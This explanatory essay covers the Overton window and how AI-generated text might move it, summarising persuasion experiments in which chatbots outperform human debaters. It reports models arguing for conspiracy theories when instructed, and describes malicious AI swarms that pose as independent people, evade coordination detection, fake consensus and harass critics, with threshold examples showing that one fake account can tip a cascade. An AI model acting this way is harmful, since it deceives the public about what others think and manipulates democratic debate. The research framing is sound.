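# The Overton window and how AI-generated content could shift it for individuals and groups

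## What the Overton window is for a society, a group and a single person

The Overton window is the range of positions on an issue that people treat as acceptable in public at a given time. Someone who defends a position inside the window can expect an argument, while someone who defends a position outside it can expect to be dismissed as an extremist and may lose an election or a friend. The name comes from Joseph Overton, an American policy analyst who developed the idea in the mid-1990s at the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Michigan. Since Overton's death in 2003, the term has spread well beyond policy, and journalists have applied it to men's footwear and the film *Cats* (Mackinac Center, 2025).

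AI systems now write, edit and spread political text. Most of them are large language models, which are trained on text and can also converse. Whether their output can move the Overton window depends on how the window is defined, and Overton's own definition was narrower than the common one.

### Overton's model

Overton's think tank neither campaigned in elections nor voted on bills, and donors wanted to know how it could influence policy. His answer was that it could change which policies voters would accept. Russell (2006), the earliest essay on the idea that the centre published for general readers, explains that legislators want re-election and risk losing it if they stray too far from what voters believe, so they keep to options that voters will accept.

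The Overton window is the range of policies on an issue that politicians can safely back at a given moment. Overton arranged the possible policies on a line from less government intervention to more, and the window covers a stretch of neighbouring policies on it. His colleague Joseph Lehman (2009) explains that Overton drew the line vertically, with the freest policy at the top, so that nobody would confuse it with left and right. Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Where the 'Overton Window' Came to Life* describes the prototype, a sheet of yellow legal paper with the numbers 0 to 100 down the side and a piece of plastic with a slot in it. The slot showed 30 to 60, so anyone who wanted a 20 per cent tax rate had to slide the plastic until it showed 20 to 50.

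Schooling is the Mackinac Center's standard example. At one end of the range of policies, the government has no policy on school attendance, and at the other, every child must attend a federally controlled school. The policies in between include vouchers for private schools, regulated home schooling, charter schools (publicly funded but independently run), a free choice among public schools, and a ban on private schools. Almost no American politician endorses either end. Politicians who win office defend policies such as tax-funded school districts and regulated private schools.

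A window can shift, as it did in the plastic example. It can also widen, say from 30–60 to 20–60, or narrow to 40–50. Real cases combine these changes. According to Russell, a Michigan politician in the 1980s could propose small changes for home schooling but could not seriously contemplate charter schools. As parents heard about alternatives that worked elsewhere, the upper edge rose to include charter schools and school choice, and the window widened. Then the lower edge rose too, because restricting home schooling had become risky. Policies can also leave the window. The United States once banned alcohol by federal law, and hardly any politician would propose that now.

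In 2006 the conservative commentator Joshua Treviño added a scale for how accepted a single idea is, with six degrees: unthinkable, radical, acceptable, sensible, popular and policy. For example, Slow Boring's *The myth of the Overton Window* places same-sex marriage between unthinkable and radical in 1991, at acceptable or even sensible by 2003, when it was still losing elections, and at popular and then law a few years later.

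In 2009 the television host Glenn Beck told viewers that politicians move the window. Lehman, who took over the idea after Overton's death and named it, replied that this is "a rare and special case". He later called the claim that lawmakers shift it "absolutely false", saying their job is to detect where the window is and move to fit it. His earlier position is easier to defend because it allows for the occasional leader who backs an unpopular policy and wins the public over. A later section weighs the evidence on how much leaders and elections affect public norms.

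Most people who use the phrase today mean something broader than the range of policies open to legislators. The Christian Science Monitor's *How Trump and Sanders broke the Overton window* defines it as the acceptable range of public discourse. This range applies to anyone who speaks, and the penalty for stepping outside it is lost standing rather than lost votes. *Strategies for preventing and reversing polarized online discourse* (2026), a simulation study, models two such windows. The "hard" window has a fixed width *w* centred on zero, and a simulated person who voices an attitude further than *w*/2 from zero pays a penalty. The "soft" window runs from the lowest to the highest attitude that the person remembers others expressing, and stepping outside it also carries a penalty. So one remembered extreme statement is enough to stretch the soft window, whoever made it and however few people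 agree. This is a modelling choice, not evidence about people, but it shows how a window could move without anyone changing their mind.

### Attitudes, perceived norms and what people think may be said

Talk of "public opinion" conflates three things that can differ. An attitude is what a person thinks of a position. A perceived norm is what that person believes others think or will tolerate. The third is the person's judgement of what people can say aloud without being penalised, which is the closest of the three to the Overton window.

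Imagine a town that is considering a ban on private cars in its centre. All the figures below are invented.

| What the survey asks | At the start | After a persuasive leaflet | After the council publishes the first survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude: do you support the ban? (share saying yes) | 60% | 66% | 60% |
| Perceived norm: out of 100 residents, how many support it? (average guess) | 35 | 35 | 55 |
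| What may be said: could you argue for it at a public meeting without people turning on you? (share saying yes) | 25% | 25% | 45% |

At the start, most residents favour the ban but think they are in a minority, so they keep quiet. The leaflet persuades more people, but the window doesn't move because each of them still feels alone. Publishing the survey moves the window a good deal without changing anyone's view of the ban. A made-up survey would have had the same effect if residents had believed it.

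Each quantity needs its own measurement. Researchers usually measure attitudes on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", but an answer to an interviewer is itself a small public statement, and people tone it down. A list experiment avoids this problem. Researchers show one random group four harmless statements and ask only how many of them each person agrees with. A second group sees the same four plus a sensitive one. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.6, about 60 per cent of people agree with the sensitive statement, and no individual has had to say so. The estimate is less precise than one from a direct question.

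The think tank Populace and the polling firm YouGov used this method in the study behind Axios' *America's secret opinions* (2024). In the same study, 61 per cent of Americans also said they kept quiet about their true views on sensitive topics. People sometimes express more support in public than they feel in private. In a later round, 47 per cent publicly backed DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, but only 37 per cent did so privately, according to Weigel, who interviewed Populace's Todd Rose for Semafor.

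Perceived norms are simpler to measure, because researchers can ask people to guess how many others hold a view and compare the guesses with the actual number. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) did this with a representative sample of 6,119 Americans in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*. Between 66 and 80 per cent supported the major climate policies in the survey, but the average guess was 37 to 43 per cent. As in the invented town, nearly everyone thought the majority view was a minority one.

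What may be said is the hardest of the three to define, partly because "may" has several meanings. Participants in *Rules of engagement* judged a man's poster in a residential neighbourhood on scales from 1 to 7. They tended to disagree with his opinion (average 3.21), leaned slightly towards allowing him to express it (4.20), and leaned somewhat more towards saying he should take the poster down to spare feelings and prevent conflict (4.67). Apparently, a person can support someone's right to speak and still want him not to use it. However, the statistical checks did not cleanly separate these answers, and in the first of the studies they looked like a single underlying reaction. The items also measure what participants themselves would tolerate, not what they expect of their neighbours.

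Behaviour is a closer measure of the window. *Conformity and Silence* (Morales and Samahita, 2025) asked Americans for their views on gender and race and, separately, whether they would publish those views online. Progressives were more willing to publish, and participants who knew that publication was possible expressed less conservative views. *What Would You Say?* (Schulz, 2024) asks people which political catchphrases they would use in an imagined social setting and varies the setting at random, so any difference in the answers comes from the setting. In *Silence and Noise* (2026), a survey about social media, participants agreed on average that their public posts differ from their private beliefs and that they feel drawn to conform. About 29 per cent said they exaggerate their true opinions. These are self-reports, but they suggest that social media posts are not a reliable direct measure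 of either attitudes or norms.

### One person's window, and a group's

Individuals have something like a window too. The psychologists Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland described it as a set of latitudes decades before Overton. A person's latitude of acceptance contains their preferred position and any others they find acceptable. Their latitude of rejection contains the positions they find objectionable, and their latitude of non-commitment contains those they neither accept nor reject.

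Sherif's *Some Needed Concepts in the Study of Social Attitudes* describes how to measure this. In the month before the 1956 presidential election, researchers gave 406 students nine statements, ranging from "a Republican victory is absolutely essential" through "it is hard to decide" to the equivalent statement for the Democrats. The students marked the statement they found most acceptable, any others they could accept, the one they found most objectionable, and any others they objected to. They could leave the rest unmarked. Students with extreme stands usually rejected more positions than they accepted, while those in the exact middle accepted and rejected equal numbers.

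How strongly people feel about an issue affects how many positions they reject, apart from how extreme their own view is. In *Personal Involvement, Social Judgment, and Action*, Sherif, Kelly and colleagues compared ten committed Indian nationalists studying in America with ten Indian students who took no part in Indian affairs. Both groups thought well of India. When sorting 50 statements about the country, the nationalists rejected an average of 30.3 and left 3.7 undecided, while the other students rejected 14.9 and left 13.2 undecided. The sample is tiny, but the comparison is fair because the researchers chose the students by their public conduct before measuring their latitudes.

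Two people can hold the same favourite position and differ entirely in what else they will hear out. Suppose that after months of reading, a voter still prefers statement C, but her rating of F has moved from "objectionable" to "no view". Her personal window is wider, but a persuasion survey that asks only for her favourite position will record no change.

Sherif also used latitudes to predict how people respond to a message. If it falls near what they already accept, they perceive it as closer to their own view than it is, and it is more likely to influence them. If it falls far outside, they perceive it as more distant than it is and may harden their position. This second prediction has not held up well. Takács, Flache and Mäs (2016), in *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts*, exposed people to others' opinions in one experiment and let them exchange opinions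 in another. Participants moved towards the other opinion, and moved more when it was further from their own. The latitudes are still useful for describing what people tolerate, but they are poor grounds for assuming that extreme content must backfire.

Sherif extended the latitude of acceptance from individuals to groups by sorting the students by the position they liked best. He counted a position as within a group's latitude if at least half its members accepted it. The latitudes of the pro-Republican and pro-Democratic students were nearly mirror images. He also thought that people learn what is tolerable largely from the groups they identify with. If so, a society contains many windows, and a remark that is acceptable in one group can be unacceptable in another. A message could also move one community's window without moving the national one.

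The journalism historian Daniel Hallin proposed a related idea in 1986, when writing about coverage of the Vietnam War. He divided topics into spheres of consensus, legitimate controversy and deviance. Journalists owed balance only to topics in the sphere of legitimate controversy. In 2013 the Swedish political scientist Henrik Oscarsson coined the term "opinion corridor" for the limits of acceptable debate in Sweden. His examples were opinions that many people held but rarely voiced, such as wanting Sweden to accept fewer refugees, which 40 per cent of Swedes did.

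### Criticisms of the concept

The most obvious objection is that political views do not fit on one line. A voter may want the government to stay out of schools but be heavily involved in hospitals, and some disputes over schooling are more about religion than the amount of government. Overton drew a separate line for each issue, which helps a little. Another option is to add dimensions. *POW* (2025) does this for 28 language models, using the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places answers on an economic and a social axis. The researchers pushed each model towards the most extreme positions it would take and plotted the area these covered as its window. The same could in principle be done with people.

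Even sympathetic accounts disagree about where the window's edges are. On the usual reading of Treviño's scale, the window begins at "acceptable", while Laura Marsh, writing in The New Republic during the 2016 presidential campaign, places "acceptable" policies just outside it. Acceptability surely fades by degrees, but a researcher can still set a threshold, as Sherif did at 50 per cent, and check whether the conclusions hold with a different one. It would be a mistake to claim that the window has moved without naming the threshold.

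A more damaging objection is that people tend to locate the window after the fact. The Mackinac Center treats Prohibition's passage into law as evidence that it was inside the window, and politicians' silence about it today as evidence that it has since left. Used this way, the concept can't be proven wrong, because the outcome determines whether a policy is counted as having been inside the window. Avoiding this requires measuring the window first, which few people who invoke it do. Researchers would ask people what they think may be said, then check whether the answers predict what politicians propose and what citizens are willing to post.

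Marsh herself argues that Overton merely repackaged the bargaining rule that whoever asks for a lot gets more than whoever asks for a little. She adds that the theory focuses on the activists who supposedly move the window and neglects the voters whose opinions change. In her view, Donald Trump did not need to move a consensus to the right, because a bloc of voters already wanted what he proposed. She also sees separate windows for the Republican base and for Democrats in a divided country, with no single window for the nation.

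The bargaining criticism applies more to a popular version of the idea than to the original. Slow Boring explains that Overton's think tank wanted to persuade people that an unpopular policy was good, and then to see it enacted. In the "mutant" version, activists propose something outrageous, whether or not it makes sense, so that a lesser demand looks moderate. Whether this tactic works is an empirical question, and experiments on extreme proposals are discussed later. Marsh's remark about separate windows is best read as a correction, and it is consistent with Sherif's findings about groups. Her point about neglected voters is harder to answer. The Mackinac texts do say that society leads and politicians follow, but they explain little about why society changes its mind. Because the window describes a state of affairs, anyone who claims that AI will move it still needs to explain how.

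### How to read a persuasion experiment

Much of the evidence on mechanisms comes from randomised experiments with the same simple design. For example, researchers might randomly assign half of 2,000 people to read an argument for the car ban and the other half to read something unrelated. Everyone then rates the ban from 0 to 100. Because the groups were assigned at random, a gap between their averages that is too large for chance to explain must come from the argument. If the readers average 53 and the comparison group 50, the persuasive effect is 3 points. To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation, which measures the typical spread of answers. If the standard deviation is 25 points, the effect is 3/25, or 0.12 standard deviations. For yes-or-no questions, researchers report the difference in percentage points.

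With a thousand people in each group and that spread, the margin of error from chance is about 2.2 points either way, so the true effect could be anywhere from roughly 1 to 5 points. The average of 3 could mean that everyone moved slightly or that a few people moved a lot. Most importantly, a rating of the ban measures an attitude, so an experimenter who wants to know about the window also has to ask the other two questions in the table.

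People who think AI will move the window disagree about which of those quantities it would affect. Some think AI could argue people into positions they used to reject. Others worry that AI-run accounts posing as many independent people could change what people believe others think. AI tools for drafting, rewording, summarising and looking things up might also tilt opinion without anyone intending it. Sceptics expect AI content to have little effect, because most people don't pay much attention to political messages and hold firmly to their existing loyalties.

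## The view that AI can argue people into positions they rejected

Conversational AI could move the window the way Overton had in mind if it can convince voters, one at a time, that an unpopular policy is good. The best evidence that it can comes from a contest between AI models and unusually persuasive people.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments comprising 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. They preregistered all four, filing their plans before collecting data. In the first three, participants rated one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100. Software then randomly matched each participant with an AI model, a human persuader or, for comparison, an AI that chatted about a non-political topic. After talking for a median of 14 minutes, they rated the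 proposal again. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

Every human group except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000, which gave them good reason to try hard. The debaters also chose the ten issues themselves and were paid for about eight hours of research.

| Human persuaders | Who they were | Their effect on attitudes (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
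|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a British fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 semi-finalists or better at major international competitions, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
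| Coached elite debaters | 43 of the same debaters after further training | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models moved attitudes by about 13 points on average. Their lead over the coached debaters was measured within the second experiment alone. Within the first experiment alone, their lead over the uncoached debaters was 6.0 points rather than 4.6.

The coaching took eight hours. Debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. The researchers also estimated a separate effect for each persuader, and the best, a coached debater, was still 4.0 points behind the AI.

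The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Eighteen canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, competed with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to get participants to give the charity part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence. Participants had little to lose by giving away part of a £1 windfall, and a later section looks at how quickly effects like this fade. Even so, Claude was more than three times as effective as canvassers who knew the cause well and worked at £140 an hour.

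### How many opponents change sides

Many opponents changed sides in these experiments, so the average gain did not come only from supporters becoming keener, which would do little for a position outside the window. Of the participants who opposed a proposal at the start, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. Some of these moves were probably small, since going from 45 to 55 counts as a conversion, and a few people would cross the midpoint just from being asked twice. The gap of 16.5 points between AI and humans therefore better reflects the AI's contribution than the 48 per cent.

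Conspiracy theories are a harder test, because many psychologists thought that evidence could not change believers' minds. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked believers to describe a theory and their reasons for holding it. The researchers gave both to GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against the theory for three rounds. Belief fell by about 20 per cent. In the first of the two studies, 27.4 per cent of believers dropped below the midpoint of the scale, against 2.4 per cent of people who chatted with the AI about something else. Costello and colleagues issued corrected data in September 2026, with 2,044 believers in the main analyses, and the reduction was still about 20 per cent. In two new experiments reported in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), 16.5 and 23.1 per cent of believers dropped below the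 midpoint.

AI can also increase people's belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited people who were unsure about a theory. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised their belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The ordinary version was about as effective in both directions. Because the participants started out undecided, the result doesn't show that AI can convert people who reject a conspiracy theory outright.

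Election studies suggest that how far AI can move people depends a lot on the subject. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), voters talked to an AI that argued for one candidate. Before the 2024 American presidential election, these conversations moved preferences by about 2.9 points on a 100-point scale. That is small compared with the other results here, but *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) estimates that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. In the Canadian and Polish elections of 2025, the effect was about 10 points. On a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, strong opponents moved by almost 15 points. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025).

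The difference may be because Americans had already heard most of what anyone could say about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. If so, AI should do best with positions people have rarely heard defended, including many outside the window. The evidence for this is mixed. In the contest with human persuaders, the AI's lead was only slightly larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points versus 5.4). Among the conspiracy believers in *Just the Facts*, whether they had heard counterarguments before made no detectable difference.

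*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) gives the highest estimate of how far AI could move people who initially disagreed with a position. It draws on 76,977 responses from British adults after conversations with 19 models about 707 political issues. The estimate is 26.5 points for an AI with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, compared with an average of 15.2 points across the conditions tested.

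### Information as the mechanism

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues think AI is more persuasive than human debaters because it delivers more information. In their first experiment, debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI models produced 294 words in under a second. In the second experiment, they therefore added an AI that had to reply about as slowly and briefly as the debaters. With these limits, AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, give or take about 1.7 points.

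The restricted AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the unrestricted one. Participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they learned were each about 12 points lower, while their ratings of their enjoyment and of how well their partner understood them were lower by roughly half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect.

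This test shows that speed and length matter, but not whether facts do, because a 55-word reply has less room for reasoning, examples and courtesy as well as for facts. Three teams have tried to isolate the effect of facts by changing what the AI talks about. In the *Levers* experiments, models told to use facts and evidence moved attitudes by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be as persuasive as they could. Models told to reframe the issue in moral terms did worse than those given the simple instruction. Lin and colleagues found that forbidding the AI to use facts cut the effect by more than half in Canada and by 78 per cent in Poland. In *Just the Facts*, an AI that had to persuade without evidence or reasoning reduced conspiracy belief by 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 for the standard version.

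*Just the Facts* also reports that when Costello and colleagues told the AI to be brief, its replies became about half as long and it persuaded just as well. This result conflicts less with the restricted-AI test than it seems to. The shorter conversations still contained 17.7 claims on average, down from 26.2. In the restricted-AI test, cutting claims to a third reduced persuasion by 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points for each halving. At that rate, brevity would have reduced persuasion in the conspiracy experiment by about 1.5 points, and the experiment could only reliably detect differences of six or seven points.

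But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to the debaters' conversations, an increase of 54 per cent, so with coaching they must have made between four and five. They still did as well as a restricted AI that made 12. Perhaps the debaters chose better arguments, or people give a human-sounding partner some credit that has nothing to do with facts.

Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81 per cent of the claims in the *Levers* experiments as accurate, but the more persuasive settings were usually less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, because telling one model to invent evidence made it less accurate but no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more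 compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A plausible explanation for the lower accuracy is that a model that has to produce 25 claims in one conversation runs out of good ones.

People are poor at noticing false claims. In the contest with human persuaders, the share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had made things up. Making the AI stick to the truth limits what it can argue for. When Costello and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its effect when promoting conspiracy theories fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, while its effect when debunking them hardly changed. The remaining effect came largely from selective use of true facts. Such a rule would weaken the case for an unpopular policy less than the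 case for a conspiracy theory, because there are usually true things to say in the policy's favour.

### Why earlier comparisons found parity

As recently as 2025, the research as a whole suggested that AI was about as persuasive as people. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found a negligible difference of 0.02 standard deviations. The results varied between studies much more than chance would explain.

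Hölbling and colleagues ended their search in May 2025, and the models they covered ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7, so the AI side was weaker than in the later contest. The format probably mattered too, because four of the seven studies compared single written messages, most of them under 200 words. If AI's advantage lies in how much it can say in a short time, limiting both sides to one short text removes most of that advantage. The researchers could not confirm that either the model or the format made a difference on its own, but seven studies are too few to settle that.

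More recent results on single messages are also weak. In an experiment with 835 people, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found that texts by GPT-4 changed views no more than neutral texts did, although a smaller model did better after training on persuasive arguments. In the *Levers* experiments, conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message. But Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for interaction, so the question is still somewhat disputed. If conversation does make the difference, the effect of mass-produced AI posts and articles is a poor guide to the effect of chatbots, and vice versa.

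### From changed minds to a changed window

These experiments measure people's attitudes rather than what they think is acceptable to say, so the AI may be like the leaflet in the invented town, which changed people's minds without shifting the Overton window.

This objection has little force for a single person, because someone who goes from opposing a proposal to supporting it has brought it inside their latitude of acceptance. It is more serious for a group, because people may not voice their new views. In another of their experiments on conspiracy theories, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. Three of the four AI models raised private belief by 16 to 23 points when they argued for the theory, but the share of participants who would post in its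 favour rose by only 4 to 9 percentage points, and none of these increases was statistically significant. When the AI argued against the theory, the share who would post in its favour fell by 24 points and the share who would post against it rose by 22. Apparently people can come to believe a conspiracy theory while still recognising that it is disreputable.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found a similar separation with real petitions on causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Talking to an AI raised the share of people who signed with their name and email address by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the effect on attitudes was almost uncorrelated with the effect on signatures (correlation 0.05). Instructing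 the AI to give information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst of eight for getting signatures.

Attitudes changed mostly among participants who did not yet support the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who already did. AI might therefore affect the window without converting anyone, by getting quiet supporters to sign their names to a position. This would work only if other people noticed the signatures and took them as evidence that the position had become respectable.

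People who change their minds but stay silent can still affect the window as Overton defined it, because politicians learn what voters want from polls and ballots, which are private. A proposal could therefore become safe to vote for in parliament while its supporters still avoid mentioning it in conversation. It is much less certain that the broader window of public discourse would also shift.

### Whether rival persuaders cancel out

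If every campaign can use the same AI, their efforts might cancel out. In the American election experiment, AI won support for whichever candidate it argued for. Vargiu and Nai point out that voters outside a laboratory hear many conflicting messages and can ignore any of them. A second conversation can also undo the first. After GPT-4o had argued for a conspiracy theory, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told participants that it had misled them, and another conversation corrected its false claims. Belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. However, the conditions were unusually favourable for the correction, because it came immediately and with an admission of deceit.

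Opponents might also make a chatbot less persuasive by calling it partisan, even if they can't rebut its arguments. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less effective at talking people out of economic misconceptions when they saw it as politically biased.

The effects cancel, though, only if the same people hear both sides from comparably good persuaders. One side may have more money or a better way to reach voters. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the companies that build the models could also decide which positions they will argue for. Models already differ in what they will argue for. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues instructed four models to promote conspiracy theories, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 nearly always complied, while GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead. It is also unclear how many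 people would choose to talk politics with a chatbot. A later section covers the evidence from ordinary use, including an eight-week field experiment.

Even if both sides used equally persuasive AI, positions that currently lack good advocates would benefit. Suppose champion debaters argue for an established position and ordinary volunteers argue for a fringe one. If opposing effects simply subtract, the established side gains 3.6 points, based on the table above. That advantage disappears if both sides switch to the same AI. The fringe side may not need much money to do this. In the *Levers* experiments, a small model that anyone can download became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o once the researchers added a second model to pick its most convincing replies.

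## The view that AI can fake public agreement

In the invented town, a survey moved the window without changing anyone's mind about the car ban, and a fake survey would have had the same effect. AI-run accounts could move the window in the same way if they can pass for a crowd of independent people, because they could then mislead the public about what the public thinks.

### AI swarms and synthetic consensus

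Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) set out this view in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, which the journal *Science* published in January 2026. Its 22 authors include Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, who also worked on the conspiracy-theory experiments. The paper defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond, need little human oversight, and can work across several platforms.

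Older networks of fake accounts mostly repeated the same messages on a schedule. Platforms catch them by looking for accounts whose behaviour is too similar to be a coincidence. The accounts in an AI swarm would write differently from one another, post at different times and remember earlier conversations, so they would be harder to catch this way.

Schroeder and colleagues worry most about synthetic consensus, which the Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy* describes as the illusion that "everyone is saying this". Suppose a few AI-controlled accounts defend the same position in each of three online communities, for gardeners, football fans and churchgoers. The communities seem unrelated, so the agreement looks like evidence of a broad majority. Some real members then repeat the position, which makes part of the consensus real.

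Faking public agreement works because people reasonably give more weight to a conclusion that ten people reached separately than to one that a single person repeats ten times. Jonas Kunst, one of the researchers, says in idw's *The next generation of disinformation* (2026) that voices are no longer independent "when a single actor can control thousands of unique, AI-generated profiles".

A swarm could also narrow the range of voices in public debate without misleading anyone about what most people think. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that it could harass politicians, journalists or academics until they withdraw from public life. People who suspect that machines write much of what they read might also retreat into private groups.

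The article presents the deepfakes and fabricated news outlets in the 2024 election campaigns as documented, along with a pro-Kremlin network of websites that seems to exist mainly to feed text to AI systems. It calls its warnings about harms to democracy, including synthetic consensus, "conditional claims". The harms are more likely where platforms reward coordinated messages and engagement, and less likely if people move to smaller communities or rely more on verified outlets. The article gives no example of a swarm changing a public norm, and it acknowledges that Russia's human-run Twitter operation in 2016 had no detectable effect on opinions.

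Schroeder and colleagues claim, without citing any support, that citizens update their opinions more on the basis of peer norms than evidence. The conversation experiments, in which much of the persuasion seems to have come from factual information, suggest that this isn't true in general. But the argument about the Overton window requires only that people look to their peers when deciding what they can safely say.

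### How people come to misjudge each other

The German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described one such process in 1974 and called it the spiral of silence. People watch for signs of which opinions are common. Because most of them fear isolation, those who think they are in the minority speak up less, except for a "hard core" who keep talking. The others' silence makes their opinion look rarer than it is, which discourages more people who hold it from speaking, and the cycle repeats.

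Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025), in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, looked for this pattern in twelve political communities on Reddit. They collected 439 responses about contentious topics that members considered acceptable to discuss there. People who thought the community mostly disagreed with them stayed silent 72.1 per cent of the time and were half as likely to post as those who thought they were in the majority. Those figures imply that people who felt they were in the majority also stayed silent over 40 per cent of the time, so fear of isolation does not fully explain the silence. The data are also self-reported, and people who feel outnumbered may be quieter for other reasons.

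An experiment that predates the current generation of AI comes closer to showing cause and effect. In *To Tweet or Not to Tweet* (2020), researchers covertly altered a Twitter post about vaccines so that most people appeared to disagree with the participant. They concluded that a false majority was enough to nudge some people into silence, though people with firm views were more likely to speak anyway. In a simulation by Ross and colleagues, cited in *Are Deep Learning-Generated Social Media Profiles Indistinguishable from Real Profiles?* (2022), a fairly small share of bots could also set off a spiral of silence.

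People can also go further than silence and say the opposite of what they think. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). In his account, a person weighs the satisfaction of being honest against the harm to their reputation, and if the harm is too great, they publicly support what they privately reject. This does more damage than silence because each false supporter adds to the pressure on everyone else. Kuran used the idea to explain why the communist governments of Eastern Europe looked secure until 1989 and then fell within months. Once some people opposed them openly, others learned how many shared their views.

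Kuran also thought that private opinion eventually follows public opinion. If nobody voices the arguments against a position, younger people never hear them. Fake agreement could therefore change attitudes in the long run, even if at first it changes only what people say. But the gap between private and public opinion can also last. *Why do Opinions and Actions Diverge?* (2025) simulates a population in which 20 per cent are unshakeably committed to a new practice. Under some settings, most of the others adopt the practice but their opinions change little.

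Under both theories, a swarm could move the window in either direction. It could make people who hold a common view feel alone, or make a rare view seem common enough to voice. The first would often be easy because such people already underestimate how many others agree with them, as Americans who support climate policies do.

### Thresholds, and what one fake voice can do

The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled this kind of process mathematically in 1978. His main example was a riot, but the model applies equally well to speaking up. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be speaking before that person joins them.

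Suppose 100 people privately hold the same unpopular view, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must voice the view before they will. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 speaks first, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to speak. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have spoken.

If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the person with threshold 0 would still speak, but nobody would follow, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two people to speak. An observer would see a mass movement in the first group and a lone eccentric in the second, although only one person's threshold differs.

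Finally, one fake account joins the silent group. Together with the person who speaks first, it makes two voices, so both people with a threshold of 2 join in. That makes four voices, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 3, and so on until all 100 people are speaking, though nobody has changed their mind. Deleting the fake account afterwards would not undo the effect, because each person now has 99 other real people speaking and no threshold is higher than 99.

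How much a fake voice achieves depends on how the thresholds are spread:

| Thresholds of the 100 people | Real speakers without fakes | Real speakers with one fake | Fakes needed for all 100 to speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 99 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3 and so on up to 99 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3 and so on up to 49, then fifty people at 60 | 1 | 50 | 10 |
| 0, then ninety-nine people at 20 | 1 | 1 | 19 |

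In the last group, 18 fake accounts would be as useless as one, and the nineteenth would bring in everybody.

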